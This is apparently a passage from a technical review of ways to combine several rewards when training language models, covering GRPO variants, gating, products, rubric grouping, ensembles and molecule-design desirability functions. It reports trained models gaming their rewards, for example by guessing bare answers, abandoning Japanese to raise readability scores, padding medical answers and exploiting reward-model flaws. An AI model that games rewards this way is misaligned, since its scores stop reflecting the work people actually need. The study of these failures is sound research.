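|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Training with fixed weights made the model worse at maths. On AIME, the hardest of the three sets, accuracy fell from 26.0% to 6.8% with fixed weights and rose to 32.0% with adaptive ones. But fixed weights gave the highest mean of the accuracy, format and length scores, which is what the equal-weight sum rewards. Adaptive weights scored 23 points higher than fixed ones on accuracy, about 24 points lower on format and about 25 lower on length. They are the better choice only if a correct answer in the wrong format is still useful.

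Giving accuracy twice the fixed weight of each other reward raised accuracy only to 45.9%. Under those weights, a wrong answer with the right format and length still earns as much as a correct answer that fails on both. The training algorithm also mattered. With equal fixed weights, PPO, an older algorithm, produced 54.3% accuracy, close to the untrained model's.

Correctness also fell when Yuan and colleagues combined it with a reward for citations using fixed weights. On questions that call for long explanations, this training raised the citation score of Llama-3.1-8B, another open model, from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered its correctness score from 21.7 to 14.8. With adaptive weights, the model scored 77.0 for citations and 65.3 for correctness. In one example of the problem, a model cited a document containing the required name and described a government department, but never gave the name.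 Adaptive weights added only about half a point to the average score when the rewards were for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together.

Most of these results come from single training runs. The 60.7% accuracy came from the best of the 12 settings tested for the adaptive method, and the others gave 54.5% to 59.1%. All 12 beat fixed weights with GRPO by a wide margin, but two ended slightly below the untrained model. The experiments are therefore better evidence that fixed weights caused harm than that adaptive weights improve mathematical ability.

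### Standardising each reward separately

A reward can also dominate a sum because it varies more than the others. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when rewards are uncorrelated and groups are large, the correlation between a reward and the advantage equals the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO standardises each reward within the group before adding them, which makes both correlations about 0.71.

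Ichihara and colleagues tested this by training models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. With ordinary GRPO, the readability score of one Llama model rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its translation accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. One English sentence scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language model judge rated the GRPO-trained model's translations better than the original model's only 36% of the time, against 69% for MO-GRPO. Ordinary GRPO did less harm to the two other models tested on Japanese, and the judge still rated their translations better than the original models' translations more than half the time.

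Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that standardising the total also discards information. Suppose a group has two answers and one of them earns no reward. GRPO gives the other answer the same advantage whether it earns one reward or two. GDPO standardises each reward before adding them up, so earning both gives twice the advantage of earning one. It then rescales the results across the whole batch of prompts, which stops the updates from growing as a designer adds rewards. Liu and colleagues report that, in training with accuracy and length rewards, GDPO achieved higher accuracy on AIME than GRPO, by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another.

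*CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a milder conflict in models that reason about images. These models sometimes give a final answer that their written reasoning doesn't support, so Cao and colleagues added a reward for consistency between the two. On one test, adding this reward to the total before standardising cut the inconsistency rate from 8.1% to 1.2%, but accuracy fell from 77.8% to 76.1%. Standardising the rewards separately cut inconsistency only to 7.4% and raised accuracy to 78.2%. Across five tests, accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower with the summed reward than with separate standardisation. Cao and colleagues suggest that late in training, the answers in a group are often equally correct but still differ in consistency, so consistency determines most of the advantage.

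Standardising each reward separately gives the rewards a similar influence on each update, but it does not make them equally easy to earn. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier than the others, training often favours it regardless of the weights. They had more success when they gave the easy reward only if the model had met a condition on the hard one.

### A theorem about easy rewards

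Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, use a simple model to explain why training may drift towards the easier reward. It has two rewards, each 0 or 1, which could stand for correctness and brevity. For a single prompt, the language model can choose among three actions:

- A useless answer earns neither reward.
- A shortcut always earns the easy reward, and with probability η it earns the hard one too.
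- A serious attempt earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns only the hard reward with probability ρ, and nothing the rest of the time.

Suppose η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9. A serious attempt is correct 91% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) and a shortcut only 10% of the time. But the shortcut has the higher expected sum, at 1.1 against 1.01, because it never comes away with nothing. For any aggregation rule f that treats the two rewards alike, the shortcut's lead in expected reward is

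(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0)).

The theorem covers symmetric rules, where swapping the two scores doesn't change the result. The result must also never fall when a score rises, and must be higher for one reward than for none. For these rules, if η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average updates drive the probability of the shortcut towards 1 from any starting point. In one simulation, the model starts by making serious attempts 45% of the time and taking the shortcut 5% of the time. Serious attempts become more common at first, but the shortcut eventually replaces them.

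Several assumptions help produce this result. The shortcut always earns the easy reward, and ρ is fixed, so the model can't get better at serious attempts, although improving them is usually the purpose of training. The proof also follows the average update and ignores random variation between groups. Even under these assumptions, the shortcut can take a million steps to win if its lead is small.

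The drift is also not always harmful. If the target is a weighted sum of correctness and brevity, serious attempts are better only when ρ times the weight on correctness exceeds the weight on brevity. In the example, a designer who weights the two equally should prefer the shortcut.

The theorem does not extend to MO-GRPO, because MO-GRPO's advantage depends on which rewards an answer earned as well as on their total. In simulations with groups of eight and ρ at 0.9, MO-GRPO can settle on serious attempts when η is above about 0.18, if serious attempts are common enough at the start. When η is lower, it drifts to the shortcut too.

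### A direct test of a product

Li and colleagues also trained language models with the minimum rule. When every reward is 0 or 1, the minimum equals the product, since both are 1 only if all the rewards are 1. The experiment therefore directly tests multiplying correctness by brevity.

The correctness reward was 1 if the final answer to a maths problem was right, and the brevity reward was 1 if the answer took fewer than 200 tokens. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B on new problems. Pass@4 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts.

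| Training reward | Correct on one attempt | Pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.049 | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
| Correctness only | 0.503 | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Sum | 0.207 | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| Minimum, or product | 0.205 | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| Li and colleagues' gate | 0.438 | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

The product did no better than the sum. With either reward, the model ended up writing a bare template with a guessed number in it. For example, when asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, a smaller Qwen model trained on the sum answered 1 without any working, but the correct answer is 4. Qwen3-4B, trained on the product, also gave nearly the same guess every time it saw a problem. Its guesses were right 20.5% of the time, and it solved 21.9% of the problems at least once in four attempts. Four independent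 guesses with the same accuracy would have solved about 60%.

A short guess that happens to be right earns both rewards, so its product is 1. A careful solution of 300 tokens has a product of 0, the same as a long wrong answer. Before training, only 0.3% of the model's answers were both correct and short. Training on the product could therefore reinforce lucky guesses but little careful work.

The theorem doesn't cover this failure, because earning one reward gives the same product as earning neither. In the two-reward model, a shortcut and a serious attempt have the same chance η of earning both rewards, so their expected products are equal. The real model's guesses always met the length limit, while its careful solutions usually didn't, and the theory leaves out this advantage.

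The product was still a sensible way to rank the finished models. The model trained with the gate gave answers that were both correct and short 33.2% of the time, so its average product was higher than that of the model trained on the product itself, which was 20.5%. Training on the product did worse because the search failed to find the higher-scoring answers, which is a risk when most of the options within reach have a product of zero.

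Qwen3-4B's starting point probably made that search harder. Before training, its answers averaged 497 tokens under a limit of 512, so the limit must have cut many of them off. Two Llama models had a limit of 1,024 tokens, and about half their answers were correct before training. When trained on the product of correctness and brevity, now defined as under 128 tokens, they learned to reason briefly and were correct 55% to 62% of the time. That was below the 77% from training on correctness alone, but only slightly below the 63% to 66% from the gate. A product can therefore work when a model already finds some good short answers. Products have beaten sums in some other training experiments.

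Multiplying a good score by a feature that isn't part of the target can make the trained model worse. In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced brevity with a deliberately irrelevant reward for negative final answers. Only about 5% of the problems had a negative solution, so on the rest no answer could earn both rewards. Training Qwen3-4B on the product of this reward and correctness made 76% of its answers negative and reduced pass@4 to 0.051. The smaller Qwen model did not collapse this way, but its pass@4 was 0.387, compared with 0.481 when trained on correctness alone.

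### Why other remedies failed

Standardising each reward separately, as MO-GRPO does, did not prevent the collapse. Qwen3-4B had a pass@4 of 0.217 when trained with MO-GRPO on rewards for correctness and brevity. Yuan and colleagues had better results with GDPO, which raised accuracy from 37.5% to 52.5% with fixed weights. But their length reward allowed up to 2,800 tokens, so a model could usually earn it while reasoning in full.

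Adding the log-sigmoids of the rewards, which some developers do to discourage very low scores, also failed. The log-sigmoid of a 0/1 reward still takes only two values, so the new total is a rescaled version of the original sum, and GRPO's standardisation removes the rescaling.

Li and colleagues also tried penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. A weak penalty did not stop the collapse, and a penalty 100 times stronger stopped nearly all learning.

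Another method raised the weight on brevity when fewer than half the answers were short and lowered it when more than half were. Once most answers were short, the weight fell to zero within about 20 steps, and training continued on correctness alone. Qwen3-4B's pass@4 still ended at 0.222, because by then the model no longer wrote the careful solutions that the correctness reward could have reinforced.

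Giving the easy reward a small weight did not reliably help either. With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, Qwen3-4B's pass@4 was 0.213. When the reward for negative answers replaced brevity at the same weight, pass@4 was 0.616, close to the 0.634 from correctness alone. But the smaller Qwen model collapsed at every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 on the reward for negative answers, and lower weights only delayed the collapse.

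Li and colleagues attribute the delay to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If all eight answers in a group for a hard problem are wrong and only one is short, the short one gets an advantage of 2.65 whether brevity has a weight of 0.1 or 1. The weight makes a difference only in groups that also contain a correct answer. In the two-reward model with ρ at 0.2, the shortcut won even when the easy reward had a thousandth of the hard one's weight. Adaptive weights have the same limitation, since no weight on accuracy can help when every answer in a group is wrong.

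Removing the division should make small weights effective again. In the two-reward model without it, serious attempts win whenever the easy reward's weight is less than ρ times the hard reward's. When Li and colleagues trained language models without the division, they used only equal weights, which usually failed, so they did not test whether small weights would work.

### A gate that still rewards long correct answers

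Li and colleagues call their own method Trust-Anchored Gating. If P is the trusted reward and A the easy one, the combined reward is

P × (1 + λA) ÷ (1 + λ),

where λ sets how much extra the easy reward adds. With λ = 1, the setting used in the main experiments, a wrong answer earns 0 whether it is short or long. A long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct one earns 1. If there are several easy rewards, each has its own λ, and the formula adds them together inside the brackets.

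The gate is a shifted product, like the one in the utility formula. As λ grows, the formula approaches the strict product P × A. With λ = 4, a long correct answer earns only 0.2, yet the smaller Qwen model was still correct on 25.4% of problems, compared with 12.5% with the strict product. GRPO's standardisation helps because, when a group contains long correct answers but no short correct ones, a reward of 0.2 has the same effect as a reward of 1. The model can therefore learn to solve problems first and then to shorten its solutions.

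Li and colleagues prove that under this rule the two-reward model drifts to serious attempts from any starting point, as long as ρ is above 0, η is below 1 and P is the hard reward. In the maths experiments with Qwen models, the gate shortened answers by 33% to 44% and lowered pass@4 by 3 to 5 points compared with training on correctness alone. The gate also worked for writing programs. Adding a reward for fast programs to a reward for passing all the tests lowered Qwen3-4B's pass@4 from 0.593 to 0.350. With the gate, pass@4 was 0.595, and the programs ran about 11% faster than with correctness alone.

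A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the sum of correctness and the reward for negative answers kept pace with correctness-only training for most of the run, but then its accuracy fell to 4.4%. Checks made only early in the run would have missed this collapse. With the gate, the model's accuracy was 71.1%.

To choose the trusted reward, Li and colleagues first train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps. They then measure each copy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model on the copy's own answers, averaged over tokens. The gate uses the reward that changed the model least. They reason that a shortcut usually requires behaviour the original model almost never showed, such as giving the same answer to every problem. In the Qwen tests, the easy reward moved the model between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness did, so the method always chose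 correctness. If the divergence had been measured on the original model's answers, the method would have chosen brevity for Qwen3-4B, because those answers rarely include the new shortcut.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a reward may change a model only slightly and still be a poor reward. If a model already ends nearly every answer with a full stop, rewarding full stops will barely change it, so the method could choose punctuation over correctness. A designer who knows which reward matters most should probably choose it herself.

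The paper is an October 2026 preprint. Li and colleagues designed the easy rewards to test the theory, and a fixed 200-token threshold and a bonus for negative answers are easier to exploit than many rewards used in practice. The gate also needs a single primary goal. If accuracy and clarity are both essential, a gate on accuracy with λ = 1 still gives half the full reward to an accurate answer that nobody can follow. Li and colleagues leave targets with several primary goals to future work.

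## Training experiments with rewards that stop a high score offsetting a low one

A gate on one trusted reward doesn't suit a chatbot that has to be both helpful and harmless. Researchers have tried several other ways to stop a high score on one reward from offsetting a low score on another. Some reshape each reward before adding them together, some multiply the rewards, and some stop raising a score once it is high enough.

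### Adding log-probabilities

Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses that people have compared. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt is meaningful. Adding 100 to both would leave the prediction unchanged, so a designer can't tell from a helpfulness reward of 3 whether the response is good.

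In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) choose a reference response for each prompt and count a response as good if people would prefer it to the reference. The probability of that preference is p = σ(r − r_ref), where r is the response's reward and r_ref is the reference's. They then train the language model on log p instead of r.

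The logarithm comes from training with a penalty on Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. If u is the reward and γ the strength of the penalty, the best possible model gives each response a probability proportional to π₀e^(u/γ), where π₀ is its probability under the original model. If u = log p, where p is the probability that the response is good, this becomes π₀p^(1/γ). When γ = 1, this is exactly the distribution of the original model's good responses, by Bayes' rule.

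Wang and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt and response, people's judgement of the response on one property is independent of their judgements on the others. The probability that the response is good on every property is then the product of the separate probabilities, and the combined reward is the sum of their logarithms. Wang and colleagues compare two responses with the same sum of raw rewards. Measured from the reference, a raw reward equals the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the response is good on that property.

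| Response | Probability good on A | Probability good on B | Sum of raw rewards | Probability good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Uneven | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

Training on the raw sum at γ = 1 does not change the ratio of the balanced response's probability to the uneven one's, while training on the transformed sum multiplies that ratio by about 1.8.

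The transformation limits how much a high score can raise the total, because log p can never exceed 0. A response with a 1% chance of being harmless enough gets −4.6 for harmlessness, so its total can't exceed −4.6, however helpful it is. Well below the reference, log p falls by about one point for each point the raw reward falls, so the transformation penalizes bad responses no more steeply than the raw reward does.

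The ceiling also weakens the incentive to exploit a reward model's errors. Suppose one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. Training on raw rewards at γ = 1 multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, although a learned reward model probably can't distinguish them reliably. With the transformed reward, the factor is 1.01.

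Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small PaLM 2 model, with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their baseline was a weighted sum of the raw rewards, for which they reported the best of nine weightings. A response won if a larger reward model, not used in training, rated it above the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum won more often at every distance from the starting model. It also won more often under best-of-n selection, with n up to 191. Best-of-n selection changes the output too little for much over-optimisation, so they credit this gain to the logical AND. Under heavier training, the raw sum deteriorated and the gap became much larger.

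Whether the log-sigmoid transformation works depends largely on the reference level. With a fixed reference of 0 for every prompt, it did worse than the raw reward. If the reference is too low, the transformed reward flattens out on mediocre responses, and if it is too high, the transformation has almost no effect. The reference levels also act like weights. When training on both properties, Wang and colleagues raised the helpfulness reference from the median to the 75th percentile because the best weighted sum of raw rewards had given helpfulness slightly more weight.

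The larger reward model that scored the results was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models used in training, so it may share their errors. Li and colleagues' failure with log-sigmoids is consistent with these results, because their rewards were either 0 or 1, which left no range of high scores for the log-sigmoid to flatten.

### A steeper penalty for low scores

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe the value of consuming a good such as bread. More bread is always better, but each extra loaf adds less than the last. The value of another loaf approaches zero as a person's supply grows without limit, and it grows without limit as the supply approaches zero.

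Their transformation has a threshold τ, which marks a satisfactory score, and a penalty factor β. In the version they chose, a reward r becomes

ln(r − τ + 1) if r > τ, and β(r − τ) otherwise.

They set τ to 0 and β to 2, and transformed only the harmlessness reward. Suppose one response has a harmlessness reward of −3 and a helpfulness reward of 4, while another has 0.5 for each. Both sums are 1 before the transformation. Afterward, the first sum is −6 + 4 = −2 and the second is 0.41 + 0.5 = 0.91.

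This is less strict than the economics suggests. The penalty below the threshold has a constant slope of 2 instead of growing without limit as the score falls, and the helpfulness reward has no ceiling. Enough helpfulness can therefore still make up for any amount of harm, although each point the score falls below the threshold takes twice the usual amount of helpfulness to offset.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the transformed rewards and on a plain sum. A larger language model then compared the responses. The table gives the share of comparisons each version won against the plain sum, excluding ties.

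| Change to the harmlessness reward | Wins on harmlessness | Wins on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper penalty and flattened high scores | 75% | 52% |
| Flattened high scores only | 88% | 7% |
| Steeper penalty only | 65% | 60% |

Training with the steeper penalty alone gave an average win rate of 62.5%, almost the same as the 63.5% for the full transformation. Training with flattening alone made the model evade questions, which is surprising because a flattened reward gives it less incentive to be cautious. The penalty and the flattening evidently interact in ways the theory doesn't predict.

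The baseline was also weak. When a user asked for hot dog toppings, the model trained on the plain sum wished them a great day and then said it was not a doctor. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tuned their transformation but gave the two rewards in the baseline equal weight. A better weighting might have closed part of the gap.

### A product that beat an average

Neither of these experiments multiplied raw scores. Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, did, while training a model with 8 billion parameters to answer questions about images. The model first decides whether a question needs step-by-step reasoning, then reasons if necessary, then answers. Its main reward is the product of three scores:

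- The judging score is 1 if the model was right about whether to reason, and 0 otherwise.
- The thinking score is the average of three 0/1 checks, which test whether the reasoning is logical, agrees with the facts and leads to the stated answer.
- The answer score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

The full reward is 0.9 times this product plus 0.1 times a score for correct formatting. If a model rightly chooses to reason, writes nonsense and then guesses the correct answer, the product is 0, whereas an average of the three scores would be two thirds of the maximum.

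The table compares the product with that average on MathVision (mathematics problems with pictures), LogicVista (visual logic puzzles) and MMMU (a broad test of questions about images). It also includes the model before reinforcement learning and, for two of the tests, a model trained on the answer score without the judging or thinking scores.

| Training | MathVision | LogicVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
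| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 58.2 | 63.0 |
| Answer score only | 47.3 | 61.4 | not given |
| Average of the three scores | 46.1 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| Product of the three scores | 49.4 | 63.8 | 66.1 |

The average did slightly worse than the answer score alone, so the extra scores helped only when Shu and colleagues multiplied them. Their explanation is that averaging let the model make up for poor judgement or reasoning by getting the answer right. But averaging also cuts the weight on a correct answer to a third, and they did not test an average that gave it more. The differences are only 2 to 3 points, and they do not report how much results vary between runs for this comparison.

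This product succeeded, although Li and colleagues' minimum rule, which gives the same result as a product when rewards are 0 or 1, led models to guess. Using 0/1 scores can't explain the difference by itself, since Shu and colleagues got better results on MathVision with 0/1 scores (49.6) than with continuous ones (47.5). They suspect continuous scores did worse because the judge model can't reliably distinguish reasoning worth 0.7 from reasoning worth 0.8.

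A more likely explanation is that the rewards in SAIL-RL support one another. Sound reasoning makes a correct answer more likely, whereas a 200-token limit makes it harder to reach one. Another difference is that Li and colleagues' models received the full product for a lucky guess. In SAIL-RL, a model that makes a lucky guess on a hard question fails the judging score if it skipped the reasoning, and usually loses most or all of the thinking score if it made some up.

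The starting points also differed. Before reinforcement learning, Shu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 400,000 examples that showed the whole sequence of judging, thinking and answering. They also removed questions that were trivial or unsolvable for it. Many of its first attempts must therefore have earned a product above zero, which was rare for Qwen3-4B. And because the thinking score is an average, a correct answer with one flaw in its reasoning still gets a product of two thirds. Shu and colleagues did not vary these features separately, so it is unknown how much each one mattered.

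A product and a minimum would also train a model differently if the scores were graded. *C-MORAL* (2026), a method for training language models to improve molecules, compares the geometric mean with a smooth minimum, −(1/k) log(e^(−kx₁) + … + e^(−kxₙ)). For scores of 0.2 and 0.8, the geometric mean rises at a rate of 1 with the lower score and 0.25 with the higher one. With k = 10, the smooth minimum's rates are about 0.998 and 0.002. A model that can improve only its higher score is therefore rewarded for doing so under the geometric mean, but hardly at all under the smooth minimum.

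### Rubric items that have to hold together

A rubric may contain dozens of criteria, and multiplying them all would give nearly every answer a zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests a compromise called ProRubric. It sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If qᵢ is 1 when the answer meets criterion i and W_k is the total weight of group k, the reward is

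(W₁ × product of the qᵢ in group 1 + W₂ × product of the qᵢ in group 2 + …) ÷ (W₁ + W₂ + …).

This changes how much an easy criterion adds to the reward. If the criteria are independent, meeting one adds, on average, the group's weight times the probability that the answer meets all the others in the group. In a group of three, that is 4% of the group's weight if the model meets each of the other two 20% of the time, and 81% if it meets each of them 90% of the time.

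The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions. A language model scored the answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
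|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall judgement | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Training on the sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text. A test on the untrained model's answers shows why the summed reward encouraged this. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. With the same criteria grouped, such a mention lowered the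 reward by 0.3.

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Changing the weights or shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it. The full version of ProRubric also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause that voids the group for an error such as delaying urgent care. Removing these clauses lowered the score by 2.3 points.

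The improvement came from no longer scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results. Partial credit within each group worked as well as all-or-nothing scoring, and so did asking the judge for one overall score. The results therefore do not show that the groups need to be all-or-nothing. With a single all-or-nothing group, all eight answers received the same reward in about two thirds of the batches, so GRPO learned nothing from those batches.

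No version brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. The paper attributes this to the remaining sum across groups, which still rewards extra material. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version with a single group has no such sum and did no better. Fine-tuning on example answers, without any reward, reached an appropriateness of 66.3.

The effect of summing the criteria also depended on the subject. In separate tests, training on the sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups.

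*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies a gate to rubrics by labelling some criteria as essential. The whole reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly met. Otherwise the reward is an ordinary weighted sum. This gate allows several primary goals, which Li and colleagues' gate does not. It also prevents one slightly harsh judgement from reducing a good answer's reward to zero.

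*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) handles criteria that depend on one another. For each question, it builds a graph of these dependencies, adjusts each criterion's score to account for them, and adds the adjusted scores. For example, an answer that recommends the wrong drug should get little credit for stating its dose correctly. The method is more selective than a product because it withholds credit only where one criterion depends on another.

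All these rules depend on the judge's scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that equally weighted criteria can have unequal influence even when the judge correctly separates answers that meet them from answers that don't. Suppose meeting one criterion raises its score from 0.1 to 0.9, and meeting another raises its score from 0.4 to 0.6. The first has four times the influence in a sum. A product doesn't correct this, since the first criterion multiplies the result by 9 and the second by only 1.5. Using the judge's stated probabilities may not soften a product much, because they tend to be close to 0 or 1.

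### Stopping each score in time

A different approach is to raise each score only while doing so still improves the target. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a real reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They estimated true quality by averaging several other automatic measures of the text. Training on either reward alone raised this average at first and then lowered it. They call the reward score at which the average peaks the proxy point.

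The two rewards were correlated, so the best pair of scores differed from the two separate peaks. Moskovitz and colleagues found this pair by fitting a surface to the results of several training runs. They then trained the model to stay as close as possible to its original behaviour while bringing each reward to its proxy point. Each reward's weight changes in proportion to θ − v, where θ is the proxy point and v is the current score, so the weight rises when the score is too low and falls when it is too high. In the version that aims for exact targets, the weight can become negative, which pushes an excessive score back down.

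This version gave the best quality at the end of training, slightly ahead of one that treated the proxy points as minimum scores. Both beat a weighted sum whose weights were chosen using the same number of runs as it took to find the proxy points. Targets 10% higher or lower than the proxy points gave worse results, as did targets based on the separate peaks. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained for three times as long, the constrained model was more stable than the one trained on the sum.

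The drawback is that someone has to measure true quality to find the proxy points. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced this work by adjusting the targets during a single run, but their method still requires regular measurements. Their experiments covered only two rewards, and they note that the range of workable targets was small, which made the search easier.

Li and colleagues list constraints among the methods developers currently use, but an adapted version did badly in their own tests. This was the method that cut the weight on brevity to zero too late to prevent a collapse. When Qwen3-4B was trained this way with the reward for negative answers, it gave negative answers 92% of the time and solved only 4% of problems in four attempts. Constrained training with that reward also collapsed on two Llama models.

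The two sets of results are compatible. Moskovitz and colleagues set their targets by measuring quality, and their rewards rose gradually. Li and colleagues used a fixed minimum for brevity, and a weight of zero does not discourage short answers. An exact target would have penalised short answers, although by then the model might have had few careful solutions left to learn from.

### Several estimates of the same thing

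The methods above combine rewards for different properties, whereas the reward models in an ensemble all estimate the same thing. Averaging their scores works well for ordinary noise, while taking the minimum guards against a response that one model scores far too highly.

Suppose three reward models each give an honest response its true value of 6. Another response is worth only 4 but exploits a flaw in the first model, and its three scores are 12, 5 and 4. The exploit gets a higher reward than the honest response if the scores are averaged (7 against 6), but a lower one if the reward is the minimum score (4 against 6).

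Neither rule removes an error that all the models share. If every model overrates bulleted lists by 3 points, a list worth 4 gets 7 from each, so its average and its minimum are both 7. If the errors of K models each have variance s² and any two have correlation c, the average error has variance s²(c + (1 − c)/K). With c = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance by 40%, and averaging more models cannot bring the reduction above 50%.

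Reward models are likely to share errors because they usually learn from similar data. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found that *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, and Li and colleagues attribute the remaining reward hacking to shared systematic errors. Training the models on different data, or on judgements from different kinds of rater, should therefore help more than adding similar models.

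Redundant proxies sometimes disagree because one of them is wrong. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) consider an assistant booking a flight for a user called Alice. She says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually chosen cheap ones. The estimate of her preferences based on what she says therefore subtracts 1 point per dollar and 9 per hour, while the estimate based on her past choices subtracts 9 per dollar and 1 per hour.

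| Flight | Estimate from what she said | Estimate from past choices | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 | −82 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 | −47 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 | −56 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 | −82 |

The average and the minimum both choose the $2 flight, which neither estimate ranks first. A product can also mislead. The standard way to combine two pieces of evidence is to multiply their probabilities under each possible set of preferences. If the two conflict because one rests on a false assumption, every set gets a very low product, and rescaling the products to add up to 1 can produce a confident but meaningless answer.

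Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend keeping a range of possible preferences that includes both estimates and the trade-offs between them. A wide range is more likely to include the true preferences but gives the assistant less guidance, and their method is a compromise between the two. In this example, the assistant should ask Alice about cost and time before it books.

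## Computational experiments in molecule design

A drug has to act on the right protein, get into the blood, resist breakdown long enough to work and be possible to make. These properties are strong complements, because a compound that fails on one is useless however well it does on the others. Computer programs now propose thousands of molecules, predict their properties and search for the highest combined score. This makes drug design a good setting for studying combined scores under strong optimisation, and chemists can check the results by making a top-scoring molecule and measuring its properties.

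Optimising a single score can quickly produce molecules that are poor in other respects. Docking software estimates how tightly a molecule fits into a protein. In *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024), the program Saturn maximised only the docking score for one protein. After 10,000 docking calculations, its best scores were about as good as those other programs had reached with 400,000. But the top-scoring molecules were heavy and greasy, and they did poorly on a standard measure of resemblance to drugs. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* describes one way this happens. A program adds long, flexible carbon chains, which raise the docking score by touching more of the protein but make the molecule harder to synthesise and less able to cross membranes.

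### Desirability functions

Mass, potency and solubility come in different units, so a designer who wants to combine them needs a common scale. A desirability function converts each property to a number from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (ideal), and the combined score is the geometric mean of these numbers. Kuhn (2016), in *The desirability Package*, credits the approach to Harrington, who proposed it for industrial processes in 1965, and the usual formulas to Derringer and Suich (1980). For a property y that should be high, with L as the lowest acceptable value and T as a value that is high enough, the desirability is

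0 if y < L, ((y − L) ÷ (T − L))^s if L ≤ y ≤ T, and 1 if y > T.

The exponent s sets how strict the function is. With s = 1, a value halfway between L and T scores 0.5, and with s = 2 it scores 0.25. If the ideal value lies in the middle of a range, the desirability rises to 1 at that value and falls back to 0 on the other side.

This scale has the meaningful zero that a product needs, and its cap at 1 stops an extreme value of one property from dominating. A molecule that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three properties has an average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. It would therefore rank above a molecule that scores 0.6 on all three if the scores were averaged, but below it if they were combined with a geometric mean.

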